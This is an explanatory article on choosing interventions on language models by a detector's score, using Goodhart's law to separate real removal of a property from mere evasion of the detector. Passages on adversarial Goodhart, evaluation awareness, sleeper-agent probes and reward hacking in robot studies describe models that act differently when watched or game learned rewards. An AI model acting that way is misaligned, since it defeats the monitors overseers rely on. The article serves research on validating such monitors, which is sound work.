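# Choosing interventions on AI models by a detector's score: telling removal of a property from evasion of the detector

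## Interventions, detectors and what can go wrong between them

An intervention on a language model is a deliberate change to the model's internals, meant to alter some property of it, such as toxicity, dishonesty or awareness of being tested. Researchers usually have thousands of possible changes to choose from, and they often choose using a detector, which is anything that scores the model's text or internal state for the property. A detector can be a text classifier, a second language model acting as judge, or a small statistical readout of the network itself. Researchers try many changes and keep the one that lowers the score most, but the score can fall for reasons that have little to do with the property.

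### Reading and changing a network

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model's layers rewrite that list one after another, and the last layer produces a prediction of the next word. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. They are like the positions of all the sliders on a sound engineer's mixing desk at one moment in a song.

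*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, explains that one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Much of the field therefore works with directions. A direction is a fixed pattern for changing many neurons' activations at once, each by its own proportion. The distance of the current activations along that pattern is a single number that may track a concept such as refusal. Sparse-autoencoder features are also directions, but they come from a large library. A second network, the sparse autoencoder, learns to rewrite any set of activations as a sum of a few entries from that library. Single neurons may still be a workable unit of analysis, however. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the neurons in one standard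 type of layer give as sparse a basis as sparse-autoencoder features do.

A probe is a small classifier, usually a weighted sum of a model's activations. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples so that the sum is high when the property is present. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the property. As Barez and colleagues stress, it does not show that the model uses that information, which may have no effect on later layers.

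Steering shifts a model's activations along a direction while the model runs. If h is the list of activations and v the direction, the model continues from h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common choice of v is the average activations on examples of one behaviour minus the average on examples of its opposite. Ablation holds a neuron, feature or direction at zero or at its average value. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the stored numbers from which the network computes its activations. The target of an intervention is the neurons, features, directions or layers it changes.

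### How good is a detector?

Researchers commonly rate a detector by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Suppose two rude replies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two polite ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The rude reply scores higher in three of the four possible rude-polite pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect detector gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that negative cases tend to score higher than positive ones.

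Some detectors do very well by this standard. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. The probe's designers built it from prompts in which the model answers yes or no when asked if it is doing something dangerous. These prompts did not need to contain the trigger, but the probe still picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99.

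AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while a flag rate, the share of cases above some cut-off, also depends on their level. If an intervention lowers every score by the same amount, the flag rate drops but the AUROC does not change.

### The rude chatbot

Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot, and a rudeness classifier flags 200 of its replies to 1,000 test prompts (20%). Engineers ablate 500 neurons one at a time, setting each to zero and rerunning the same prompts, and keep the ablation that leaves the fewest flags. With that ablation, the classifier flags 50 replies (5%). The classifier is the selection detector because the engineers used its score to choose the intervention.

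They have shown that this classifier now flags fewer replies on these prompts. That does not establish that the chatbot is less rude, because the flag rate is not the same as the share of replies that are truly rude, before or after the change.

The property may be gone, or mostly gone. In that case, the chatbot that used to belittle customers now answers them civilly, so the detector flags fewer of its replies.

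The rudeness may instead be hidden from this detector. If the classifier relies heavily on insults and swear words, an ablation that removes those words will remove the flags, but the chatbot can still be rude through sarcasm and condescension.

Or the ablation may have damaged the model. A chatbot that answers every complaint with "I see" or half a sentence is rarely rude, because it says hardly anything.

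The possibilities can also combine, so that part of the drop from 20% to 5% is real, part is concealment and part is breakage. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, warns that steering may suppress visible symptoms without changing the underlying computation, and that a vector that improves one behaviour may make the text less coherent. Barez and colleagues similarly say that trying to erase a concept from the activations may leave some of the information behind or damage other concepts.

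Five further tests can help distinguish the outcomes. The engineers can apply a held-out detector, which existed before the intervention and played no part in choosing it. They can also apply a retrained detector, which they train from scratch on the chatbot after the ablation, with new labels. People can read a sample of the replies. For a direct behavioural test, the engineers would send the chatbot messages from angry customers and count how often it insults them and how often it solves their problem. For a test of general ability, they would ask it questions unrelated to manners.

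| Test | Rudeness removed | Rudeness hidden from the classifier | Chatbot damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out detector | Few flags | More flags than the selection detector gives, unless both have the same blind spot | Few flags |
| Retrained detector | Few flags | Flags return towards the old rate | Few flags |
| Human reading | Civil, useful replies | Rude replies in a new style | Empty, repetitive or garbled replies |
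| Direct behavioural test | Few insults, problems solved | Customers still belittled | Few insults, few problems solved |
| General ability test | Score holds | Score holds | Score usually falls |

Neither extra detector separates a civil chatbot from a broken one. The ability test catches most breakage, but it can't show whether the rudeness is gone or only hidden. It can also miss narrow damage. For example, a chatbot might pass an arithmetic exam and still stop replying whenever a customer complains. Human readers can in principle tell all three outcomes apart, but they are slow and do not always agree on what counts as rude.

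### Goodhart's law

Economists met the same problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply as a way of controlling inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns were in the measures that the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern which has held in the past tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The first-person account in *Goodhart’s law* (2018) describes this as a humorous, throwaway line with only limited observation behind it. The version most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audit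 in British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (A target in Strathern's sense is a figure to aim for, not a part of a network.)

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that the slogan covers. In the paper, G is the true goal, M is the metric that stands in for it, and someone keeps only the options for which M is above a threshold. In the chatbot's case, G is the real reduction in rudeness that an ablation causes, and M is the fall in the flag rate.

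Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect metric. In the simplest model, M = G + noise, so an option with a very high M probably has both a high G and noise that happened to raise its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which is about the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The ablation that scored best out of 500 is likely to be good, but its true effect is probably smaller than the 15-point drop. How much smaller depends on how many candidates the engineers tried and how noisy the score is. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is also the easiest Goodhart effect to handle, since the engineers can lower their estimate to allow for it.

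Extremal Goodhart arises when selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads low above its design speed. The rudeness classifier learned from ordinary replies, where a low score did go with politeness. If an ablation turns the chatbot's output into fragments, the classifier must score text unlike anything in its training data. A low score on such text is very weak evidence of politeness, so the search can select a damaged model.

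How much harm a wider search does depends on rare, extreme cases. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports theoretical results on the tails of two distributions, one for the goal and one for the discrepancy between the metric and the goal. When the goal has the heavier tail, more optimisation keeps helping. As the discrepancy's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. Suppose the best ablation that really reduces the chatbot's rudeness cuts it by a third, while one ablation in ten thousand breaks the model and brings the detector's flags to zero. Engineers who try only 500 ablations will probably choose one that really reduces rudeness, but engineers who try a million will almost certainly choose one that breaks the model.

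Causal Goodhart comes from intervening. Rudeness leads to swearing, which leads to flags, so flags are a fair sign of rudeness as long as nobody interferes with the chain. An ablation that stops the swearing breaks the chain, so the flags disappear even though the model is still rude. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intermediary intervention. They distinguish it from metric manipulation, where someone sets the metric directly, like a teacher who changes the grades.

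Metric manipulation can easily happen by accident when the detector is a linear probe. Let the probe's score be w·h + b, where w is its list of weights and b is a constant. Steering at the layer the probe reads adds αv to h, which changes the score to w·h + αw·v + b. The added term is the same for every input, so with the right sign of α every score falls equally, and the probe separates rude from polite as well as before. Ablating the direction w instead replaces h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. The score is then b for every input, so the probe is useless, with an AUROC of 0.5. But this result follows from the algebra alone and would hold even if the chatbot's replies had not changed, for instance because the network carries the same information along other directions.

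Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. A contractor whose fee depends on the flag rate might look for ablations that fool the classifier. A more capable chatbot might recognise when someone is scoring its replies and be polite only then. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training that pushes hard on a learned score, did not cover this variant because the models of the time were too weak for such strategies, and it cautioned that its results might not carry over to stronger ones. The category fits awkwardly with the others because, as *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* points out, it is defined by agents, while the regressional and extremal variants are defined by statistics, though the critic minded this less on reflection.

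A model can evade a detector without any intent to deceive, though people tend to take "evading the detector" to mean that the model is scheming. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) treats the question of whether a model learns to evade a probe or to drop the behaviour as an instance of Goodhart's law, which requires no intent. In the case of the 500 ablated neurons, the engineers keep whichever ablation lowers the score most, even if it conceals the property instead of removing it.

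*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) comes close to demonstrating this directly. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four pretrained language models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt and switched on only when an intervention pushed the network outside its normal range. Liu and Chen then used a standard method that trains a direction so that swapping the activations along it changes the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she" after "The king from Paris said that". The models' own weights stayed fixed throughout. On this pronoun task, for the kinds of pathway that show up as abnormal activity in single units, 81–100% of the successful interventions got most of their effect through the planted pathway. Simple checks on how unnatural the edited activations looked did worse than chance at detecting these cases, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46.

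Liu and Chen planted the shortcuts themselves, so the experiment is better evidence about the search than about ordinary models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted shortcuts, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on abnormal activity in single units. In an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one restricted form of the search on a grammar task. Both figures could be too low, because the test doesn't reliably detect shortcuts in which each unit stays within its usual range but the combination is unusual.

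## Define the property and test what the detector responds to

The engineers with the rude chatbot searched for the ablation that produced the fewest flags, but they never decided what would count as polite. They should first have written down what they would need to observe to agree that the rudeness was gone. "The classifier flags fewer than 5% of replies" won't do, because it only restates the score. They might instead write that when a customer complains, the chatbot does not insult, blame or talk down to them, and still tries to solve the problem. Someone who has never seen the classifier could read a hundred replies and count how many break that rule.

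Social scientists have long had to define ideas such as democracy and media bias before measuring them. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend doing the same for AI systems. They separate the broad idea, with its competing meanings, from an explicit definition, and both from the instruments and the final measurements. Their example is text that demeans social groups. They first choose the groups, then draw on earlier research for patterns that mark such text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The measurement is the total number of times these patterns occur. Nobody needs to recruit annotators or train a classifier until these choices are made. A colleague with no knowledge of machine learning might read the definition and object that it leaves out common slurs. That gap is much harder to notice when the only definition is whatever a classifier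 learned from its training data.

The definition should also specify which observable things are part of the property and which only tend to occur with it. An insult is part of being rude. Swearing often accompanies rudeness, but a chatbot can swear in sympathy with a frustrated customer, and it can be vicious without swearing. Swearing is therefore a trace, which is something a detector can pick up that tends to occur with the property. Removing every insult makes the chatbot less rude by definition, but it may stop swearing and still be just as rude.

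### From property to trace to score

Many detectors depend on a chain in which the property produces a trace and the trace raises the score. In the causal Goodhart example, rudeness leads a chatbot to swear, and a classifier flags the swearing. An intervention that reduces the rudeness lowers the flag rate, but so does one that breaks either link. If rudeness no longer leads to swearing, the chatbot is still rude but uses clean language. If swearing no longer leads to flags, the chatbot might still swear, but in a language the classifier does not cover.

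Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, formalize this distinction. In their example, a software company screens job applicants with a classifier that counts their contributions to open-source projects, and the applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, their skill rises along with their score, which Miller and colleagues call improvement. They call it gaming if good engineers merely happen to contribute more, because the score then rises without any change in skill. The test is what a person's true skill would have been if they had changed these features, and the same counterfactual test applies to a search over ablations. The company cannot tell from data on past applicants which case it is in, because skill and contributions go together in both. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who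 can reliably design classifiers that cause improvement must also have solved a causal inference problem.

A detector that responds only to a trace of a property can still lead to a good choice. In one of their examples, a feature x contributes to skill y, and the classifier measures only a trace z that skill produces. A candidate could fake z directly, but if changing x and z together takes less effort than changing z alone, the candidate will change both, and skill will rise even though the classifier doesn't measure x. Likewise, a detector of swear words could lead the engineers to an ablation that reduces rudeness, if the ablations that cut swearing most do so by reducing the contempt behind it. Whether they do depends on which ablations are available, and the detector's accuracy is weak evidence either way.

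Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose that for a psychological test to be valid, the attribute it measures must exist, and variations in that attribute must cause variations in the scores. This is a stricter standard than a high AUROC, which requires only that scores and labels correlate in one dataset, and they can do so by accident.

### Full stops and machine-written text

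Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such an accident in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. One of their 113 yes-or-no classification tasks was to tell text by ChatGPT-3.5 from text by humans. They ran each text through another language model, Gemma-2-9B, and recorded the model's sparse-autoencoder features at the last token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark). One feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. They then found that the machine texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space, so a full-stop feature read only at the last token could sort the two groups fairly well.

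Suppose a researcher wanted to remove whatever makes text machine-written, and chose this feature for its AUROC. Ablating it would lower its score and bring its AUROC down to 0.5. The ChatGPT texts would not change, because Gemma was only reading them. If Gemma had been the writer, the researcher could reasonably expect a change in punctuation at most. The full stops may come only from how someone collected and stored the texts, in which case machine authorship did not cause them.

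Authorship is a fact about where a text came from, so no edit to the text, or to a model that reads it, can change who wrote it. Even with a better feature, nobody could say what the absence of authorship would look like after an intervention. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, looked for neurons that carry information about authorship in BERT, an older language model that read the texts in the study but wrote none of them. For each of six text generators, they found 45 to 62 neurons, out of 9,216, from which a probe could identify machine text with 86.5–97.2% accuracy. Holding the selected neurons at their average values could not change who wrote the texts, and it barely changed the accuracy of a probe that read all 9,216, because the information is spread redundantly across the network.

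Style is a more sensible property to remove, because a model can write differently. Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the features in a smaller Gemma model that best distinguish machine text, and linked several to habits of style, including wordy introductions, repetition and excessive formality. An engineer who wants a model to repeat itself less can define success without a detector, as readers finding fewer restated points in answers that contain the same information.

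A feature that seems to represent a style may respond to something simpler. Kuznetsov and colleagues found two features that were each good at identifying text from one family of models but were also very sensitive to sentence length. The features for general style worked less well on scientific papers than on text about finance or medicine.

### One score for two kinds of awareness

A definition can also be too broad. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and it is verbalized if the model says so in its reasoning or its reply. Researchers often report it as a single rate, but *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) splits it by what the model thinks the test is for. A model may write that the user is testing its abilities, such as whether it can follow complicated instructions, or its limits, such as whether it will refuse.

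They gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the 55 harmful requests from the FORTRESS safety test set that provoked the most awareness, and collected 500 replies to each. GPT-5-mini then sorted the replies by written rules. A reply counted as showing awareness of a test of limits only if the model attributed that aim to the user. A dangerous topic or a debate about whether to refuse was not enough. A separate pass removed false positives in which the model had interpreted its own task as evaluating something.

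A human grader who could not see the labels checked small samples. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was about 0.80 for whether awareness was present (40 replies) and for each of the two kinds (54 replies). GPT-5-mini often missed replies that showed both kinds.

| What the model says | Share of all replies | Refusal rate | Share of aware replies, unsteered | Share of aware replies, steered away from awareness |
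|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a test | 65.1% | 34.7% | – | – |
| The user is testing my abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% | 28.9% | 18.7% |
| The user is testing my limits | 10.9% | 79.8% | 43.9% | 37.7% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% | 8.7% | 1.7% |
| A test, but no stated aim | 4.0% | 77.2% | 18.5% | 41.9% |

(The last two columns do not follow from the first, presumably because they give each request equal weight.)

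Compared with replies that mention no test, replies that mention a test of abilities are slightly more likely to be refusals, and replies that mention a test of limits are more than twice as likely. Suppose 100 replies mention a test of abilities, another 100 mention a test of limits, and an intervention can remove one kind of awareness entirely. Removing either kind would halve the awareness score. If the affected replies were then refusals only as often as unaware replies are, removing awareness of abilities tests would prevent about 8 refusals, and removing awareness of limits tests would prevent about 45.

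Some of that difference arises because the two kinds of awareness tend to appear on different requests. When every request counts equally, the gap in refusal between the two kinds shrinks from 37 points to 25. To test the effect directly, Zhuang and Aranguri took replies that had shown no awareness, inserted a sentence about being tested into the model's reasoning, and let it continue. The model refused 48.8% of the time when the sentence mentioned a test of its ability to follow complex instructions, and 70.7% when it mentioned a test of its ability to refuse. The kind of awareness does seem to affect refusal, although the second sentence is close to a hint to refuse, and one of the five sentences about abilities raised refusal slightly compared with a neutral "testing me".

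They then steered the model away from awareness, using a direction built from 16 pairs of prompts, at a strength of −0.6. Among the replies that still mentioned a test, the share about abilities fell by ten percentage points and the share about limits by six, while the share with no stated aim more than doubled. About 80% of the remaining awareness was of the two kinds that had gone with the most refusal before steering, up from 62%. The estimates are rough (the 95% interval for the share with no stated aim runs from 32% to 53%), partly because steering left no aware replies to some requests. The comparison also cannot show whether steering changed what particular replies said or eliminated one kind more often. But a researcher who reported only the percentage of awareness suppressed would miss this shift in the kinds of awareness that remained, whether or not the suppression altered the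 model's behaviour.

### Checks to run before the search

Once researchers have defined the property, they can test the detector against that definition before using it to choose interventions. The easiest check is to read the texts that score highest, preferably from a large general collection. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe, trained on the same human and ChatGPT texts, over 2.8 million tokens of varied text, it too responded most strongly to punctuation.

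Automatically generated feature descriptions are a poor substitute for this reading. A language model described the full-stop feature as "statistical or numerical data", and described another feature, which identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.99, as the names of researchers and scientific authors. Reading can also expose wrong labels in the data. One feature appeared to fire on ungrammatical sentences but often did not match the labels in a standard grammar dataset, and many of the mismatched sentences were in fact ungrammatical.

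Researchers can also train a simple classifier on the words alone. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, did this for a set of 400 prompts that several studies had used to score probes for evaluation awareness. Word counts alone separated the test prompts from the real user requests with an AUROC of 0.993. The test prompts were multiple-choice questions, so words such as "choice" and "choices" identified them.

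Noël then took the pairs of prompts behind one published set of directions and randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as the positive example. The resulting directions carried no information about evaluation, but they still reached 70–116% of the published scores. A high score on these prompts is therefore weak evidence that models are aware of tests, though this result does not show that they are unaware.

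Some probes pass this kind of test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that use a model's activations to predict which capabilities a query calls for. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three classifiers that saw only the text.

A more direct check uses minimal pairs, which differ only in the property. For the chatbot, the engineers could write the same refusal of a refund twice, once civilly and once with condescension, with no swearing in either. A rudeness detector should score the condescending version higher. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to build a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a task and match in style, length and topic, but one reads like a test and the other like an ordinary request.

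However, the pairs need varied wording. Noël put the same tasks inside 36 combinations of test and non-test phrasing and computed a direction from each. Two directions from the same phrasing but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 unrelated). For different phrasings, it was only 0.37. A researcher who uses a single phrasing may therefore find a direction that overlaps only modestly with those from other phrasings.

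The opposite check changes a suspected trace while holding the property fixed, and the score should barely move. *UNMASK* (2026) applies this check to classifiers that estimate the probability that one sentence follows from another. Removing the word overlap between the two sentences lowered that probability by 15 percentage points on average.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied both the property and the trace. Probes for evaluation awareness are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from casual user requests. A probe trained this way on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the casual requests. But it also flagged 94.5% of ordinary requests rewritten in a benchmark format, and it missed every test prompt in a conversational format. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without the benchmark format,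 had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the prompt's format.

Training on all four combinations cut the false alarms on reformatted requests to 7.2%, and the new probe classified every conversational test prompt as a test. These results are encouraging but less conclusive than they look, because the prompts used to evaluate the probe came from the same four collections as its training prompts, and it may have learned to identify the collections. The conversational "tests" were also only opening lines from a dialogue dataset, and it is unclear why a model would treat them as tests.

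Data from another source help with this problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports on probes for harmful requests in four models. On XSTest, the prompt set that supplied their training data, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.878–0.931, well above the 0.728 reached by the best classifier that used only the text. On OR-Bench, which other researchers wrote using a different method, the probes fell to 0.669–0.840, against 0.640 for a text classifier. They flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that merely sound harmful (lie detectors can also raise more false alarms on new data). A cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

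A change of language alone can cause such a drop. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. In French the AUROC was 0.64, because the feature did not fire on the French phrase at all. If engineers ablated such a feature to stop a model from discussing a topic, an English test set could show complete success while the model still discussed the topic in French.

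All these checks test the detector on the model before the intervention. Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers must examine an instrument's validity again whenever they use it in a new context, and an intervention creates a new context. The rudeness classifier might pass every check on the original chatbot and still fail on the edited one if the ablation changes how the chatbot expresses rudeness.

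## Choose which neurons, features or directions to change

With a detector that passes these checks, the engineers must still decide which part of the chatbot to change. They ablated 500 neurons one at a time, but there are other ways to choose a target.

They could run the chatbot once on their 1,000 prompts, record every neuron's activations, and rank the neurons by how well each one alone separates the 200 replies the classifier flagged from the other 800. They would then change the highest-ranked neurons.

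They could rank neurons by how much changing each one moves the classifier's score, as they did with the 500 ablations. This is much slower, because each candidate needs its own set of replies.

Or the engineers could work out how the chatbot comes to be rude, and change the neurons that carry out one step of that process. Suppose some neurons register that a customer is complaining, later ones represent the customer as being at fault, and the last ones turn this into words. The engineers might change the neurons that represent fault, expecting that a chatbot that doesn't blame its customers will rarely insult them.

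These methods can choose different neurons in the same chatbot. A neuron that is active whenever a customer is angry could predict flags very well, because angry customers get most of the rude replies, but ablating it might not change any replies. A search by score could favour a neuron that only makes swear words more likely, even though ablating a neuron that represents fault might remove more of the rudeness and fewer flags.

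### Neurons that predict toxicity

In *SGM*, Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) choose neurons by how well their activations predict toxicity, in models that take images as well as text. They built 2,163 pairs of examples, each pair with a toxic and a harmless response to an image, and ran the model on all of them. They recorded each neuron's highest activation in each example, then calculated the AUROC for separating toxic examples from harmless ones by that value.

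If a neuron's AUROC, a, is above 0.5, SGM multiplies its activations by 2(1 − a) whenever the model runs. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.8 keeps 40% of its activation, one at 0.55 keeps 90%, and a perfect predictor, at 1, keeps none. SGM doesn't change neurons below 0.5, because the formula would give them factors above 1 and amplify them.

Ranking neurons by prediction takes much less computation than ablating each one. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the main model in the study, has about 836,000 neurons in the layers that SGM changes. Ablating them one by one and rerunning the study's 313 test prompts for each neuron would take a single processor about 19 years, if it generated one reply at a time at 2.3 seconds per reply.

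SGM cut LLaVA's rate of harmful replies from 45.0% to 4.5%, as graded by GPT-4. GPT-4 had also helped to pick the toxic images and had rewritten toxic responses as harmless ones, so its errors in judging toxicity could have affected both the choice of neurons and the grade. Three human annotators also judged the test replies and found that the rate fell from 48% to 5%, so such errors can't explain much of the drop. The toxic examples came from prompts to describe an image in profane or abusive language, and the tests used the same kind of prompt, so the result covers only a narrow kind of toxicity.

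The study also gives a good example of two interventions that we cannot tell apart by a score. Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen calculated a second set of factors for the same model with an earlier method, which uses the same formula but text-only labelled examples.

| Intervention on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmful replies | Replies under 50 tokens | Median length in tokens | Share of general ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
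| Factors from text alone | 6% | 161 of 313 | 23 | 78.7% |
| Factors from images and text (SGM) | 6% | 3 of 313 | 88 | 92.9% |

An engineer who looked only at the harmful rate would have no reason to prefer either, although one of them cuts half the model's replies short.

### Features that detect and features that produce

As with probes, a component that predicts a property may do little to produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately for sparse-autoencoder features in two Gemma models. They used the model's weights to list the output tokens that each feature's direction favours. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model processed the neutral opening "In my experience," and measured how much more likely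 the listed tokens became.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature, active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over. A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount produced readable sentences about hair. Input scores were highest in early layers and output scores in late ones, so ranking features by how well they predict a property may favour early layers, where steering works badly.

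Arad and colleagues then used AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Dropping every feature with an output score below 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. They report a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing against the benchmark's original results for this type of feature, so part of it must come from other differences in how they steered. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.07.

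Rankings by prediction also miss useful features that score low. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026), the usual procedure steers with the 100 features that best distinguish, say, toxic from harmless text. Liu, Wang and Zou kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from those ranked 51 to 150, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of the resulting sets beat the top 100, though the best of 32 will look good partly by luck.

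They attribute this to sparse autoencoders often splitting one concept into several similar features, only some of which rank highly. Adding the close neighbours of top-ranked features raised the success rate on detoxification from 80.8% to 85.3% for one ranking method in Llama-2-7B. For the same method in Gemma-2-2B, the rate stayed at 73.8%.

Researchers can also automate the choice, selecting features by their effect. *Control Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that learns which feature to amplify at each token and logs its choices so that people can inspect them.

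### CausalDetox: a causal score from labelled text

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, try to rank attention heads by their causal role without changing each one. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information from one token to another. Models of the size studied in the paper typically have about 1,000 of them.

Their ranking uses the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which is the probability that a text would be toxic if a head carried some feature and would not be toxic if the head did not carry it. If, out of 100 texts, 50 would be toxic with or without the feature, 20 would be non-toxic either way, and 30 would be toxic only with it, the PNS is 0.3.

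Nobody can observe the same text both with and without the feature, so Wang, Chen and colleagues estimate a lower bound from labelled examples. They fit a linear model that predicts the toxicity label from the head's output, z, and from c, a summary of what all the heads' outputs share on that text, such as its topic. Each text contributes (β·z)² + 2(β·z)(γ·c), where β and γ are the fitted weights on z and c, and z and c are measured relative to their averages. The head's score is the sum of these contributions divided by twice the linear model's error variance, so a head scores high if its output changes the predicted label a lot.

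This calculation does not change any head, so it is closer to ranking by prediction than its name implies. Wang, Chen and colleagues do not claim to have identified the model's full causal structure, and they offer an ablation test as supporting evidence. In LLaMA-3-8B, ablating the 36 heads with the highest PNS scores lowered average toxicity from 0.250 to 0.209. Ablating the 36 heads with the most accurate probes lowered it only to 0.239 and damaged the text much more. Ablating the 12 heads with the most accurate probes raised toxicity slightly.

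The main experiment compares CausalDetox with an older method, inference-time intervention (ITI). Both steer the selected heads towards their average output on non-toxic text, but ITI selects the heads whose probes are most accurate. Both methods rank heads using linear models trained on pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. Another language model, Vicuna-13B, wrote the pairs for two of the datasets, and people rewrote toxic sentences politely for the third. Neither method ranks heads with Detoxify, the separate classifier that grades the results by giving each reply a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Detoxify may still have influenced the choice of target, because Wang, Chen and colleagues justify the number of heads and the steering strength partly by its scores.

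| LLaMA-3-8B | Unmodified | ITI | CausalDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify score, ToxiGen | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.183 |
| Detoxify score, Implicit Hate | 0.299 | 0.236 | 0.214 |
| Detoxify score, ParaDetox | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.364 |
| Toxicity rated by people (0 or 1) | 0.240 | 0.203 | 0.184 |
| Fluency rated by people (0 to 2) | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.79 |

Averaged over the three datasets, the Detoxify score fell by 25.6% with CausalDetox and by 19.6% with ITI. Human toxicity ratings fell slightly less, by 23.3% and 15.4% respectively, which roughly matches the classifier's result for each method.

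The human ratings are much weaker evidence for CausalDetox over ITI. They cover 60 prompts, and the two raters were authors of the study, although they did not know which method had produced which reply. With 120 ratings per method, a difference of 0.019 amounts to about two ratings. (The published averages also don't correspond to any whole number of ratings out of 120, so there may have been some unreported weighting or exclusion.)

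In the same study, choosing the setting with the lowest toxicity score would have produced mostly gibberish from both LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. On ParaDetox, LLaMA-3-8B's lowest Detoxify score was 0.011, which came from steering 72 heads at double strength. GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency of that output at 0.45 out of 2, down from 1.47 for the unmodified model. Mistral-7B's lowest score was 0.046, with a fluency of 0.30.

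### High scores and failed tasks

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 workshop paper, found the same gap between score and success in robot control, where measuring success doesn't require judging text. It examined sparse-autoencoder features in Octo-Base, a network that controls a simulated robot arm. Some features tracked the task and its phases, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. A simple program then generated several candidate action sequences at each step and carried out the one with the highest feature score.

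The chosen actions scored far above random ones, but the robot completed its task in only one of four episodes, while the unmodified network had succeeded in all four. Choosing actions at random, or by the score of random features, also gave one success in four.

Four episodes is a tiny sample. If five successes fell at random among eight episodes, a split as uneven as four to one would occur about one time in seven. The comparison also favors the unmodified network, because the study used starting conditions in which that network was known to succeed. The experiment shows that a search can raise this score a lot without any visible benefit, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens.

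*CriticHack* (2026), a larger robot study, found that learned rewards improved task success but also strengthened an unwanted behaviour. Robots learned to open a drawer using reward models that judge progress from images. With three such models, both the success rate and the rate of failures involving the wrong object rose. When the simulator rewarded task completion instead, success rose at least as much and the rate of wrong-object failures did not change.

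### Edits placed by mechanism

Most of the evidence on choosing by mechanism comes from attempts to make models forget facts. In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that they could change a fact by editing weights somewhere other than where existing methods had located it. This cast doubt on whether locating a fact helps to edit it.

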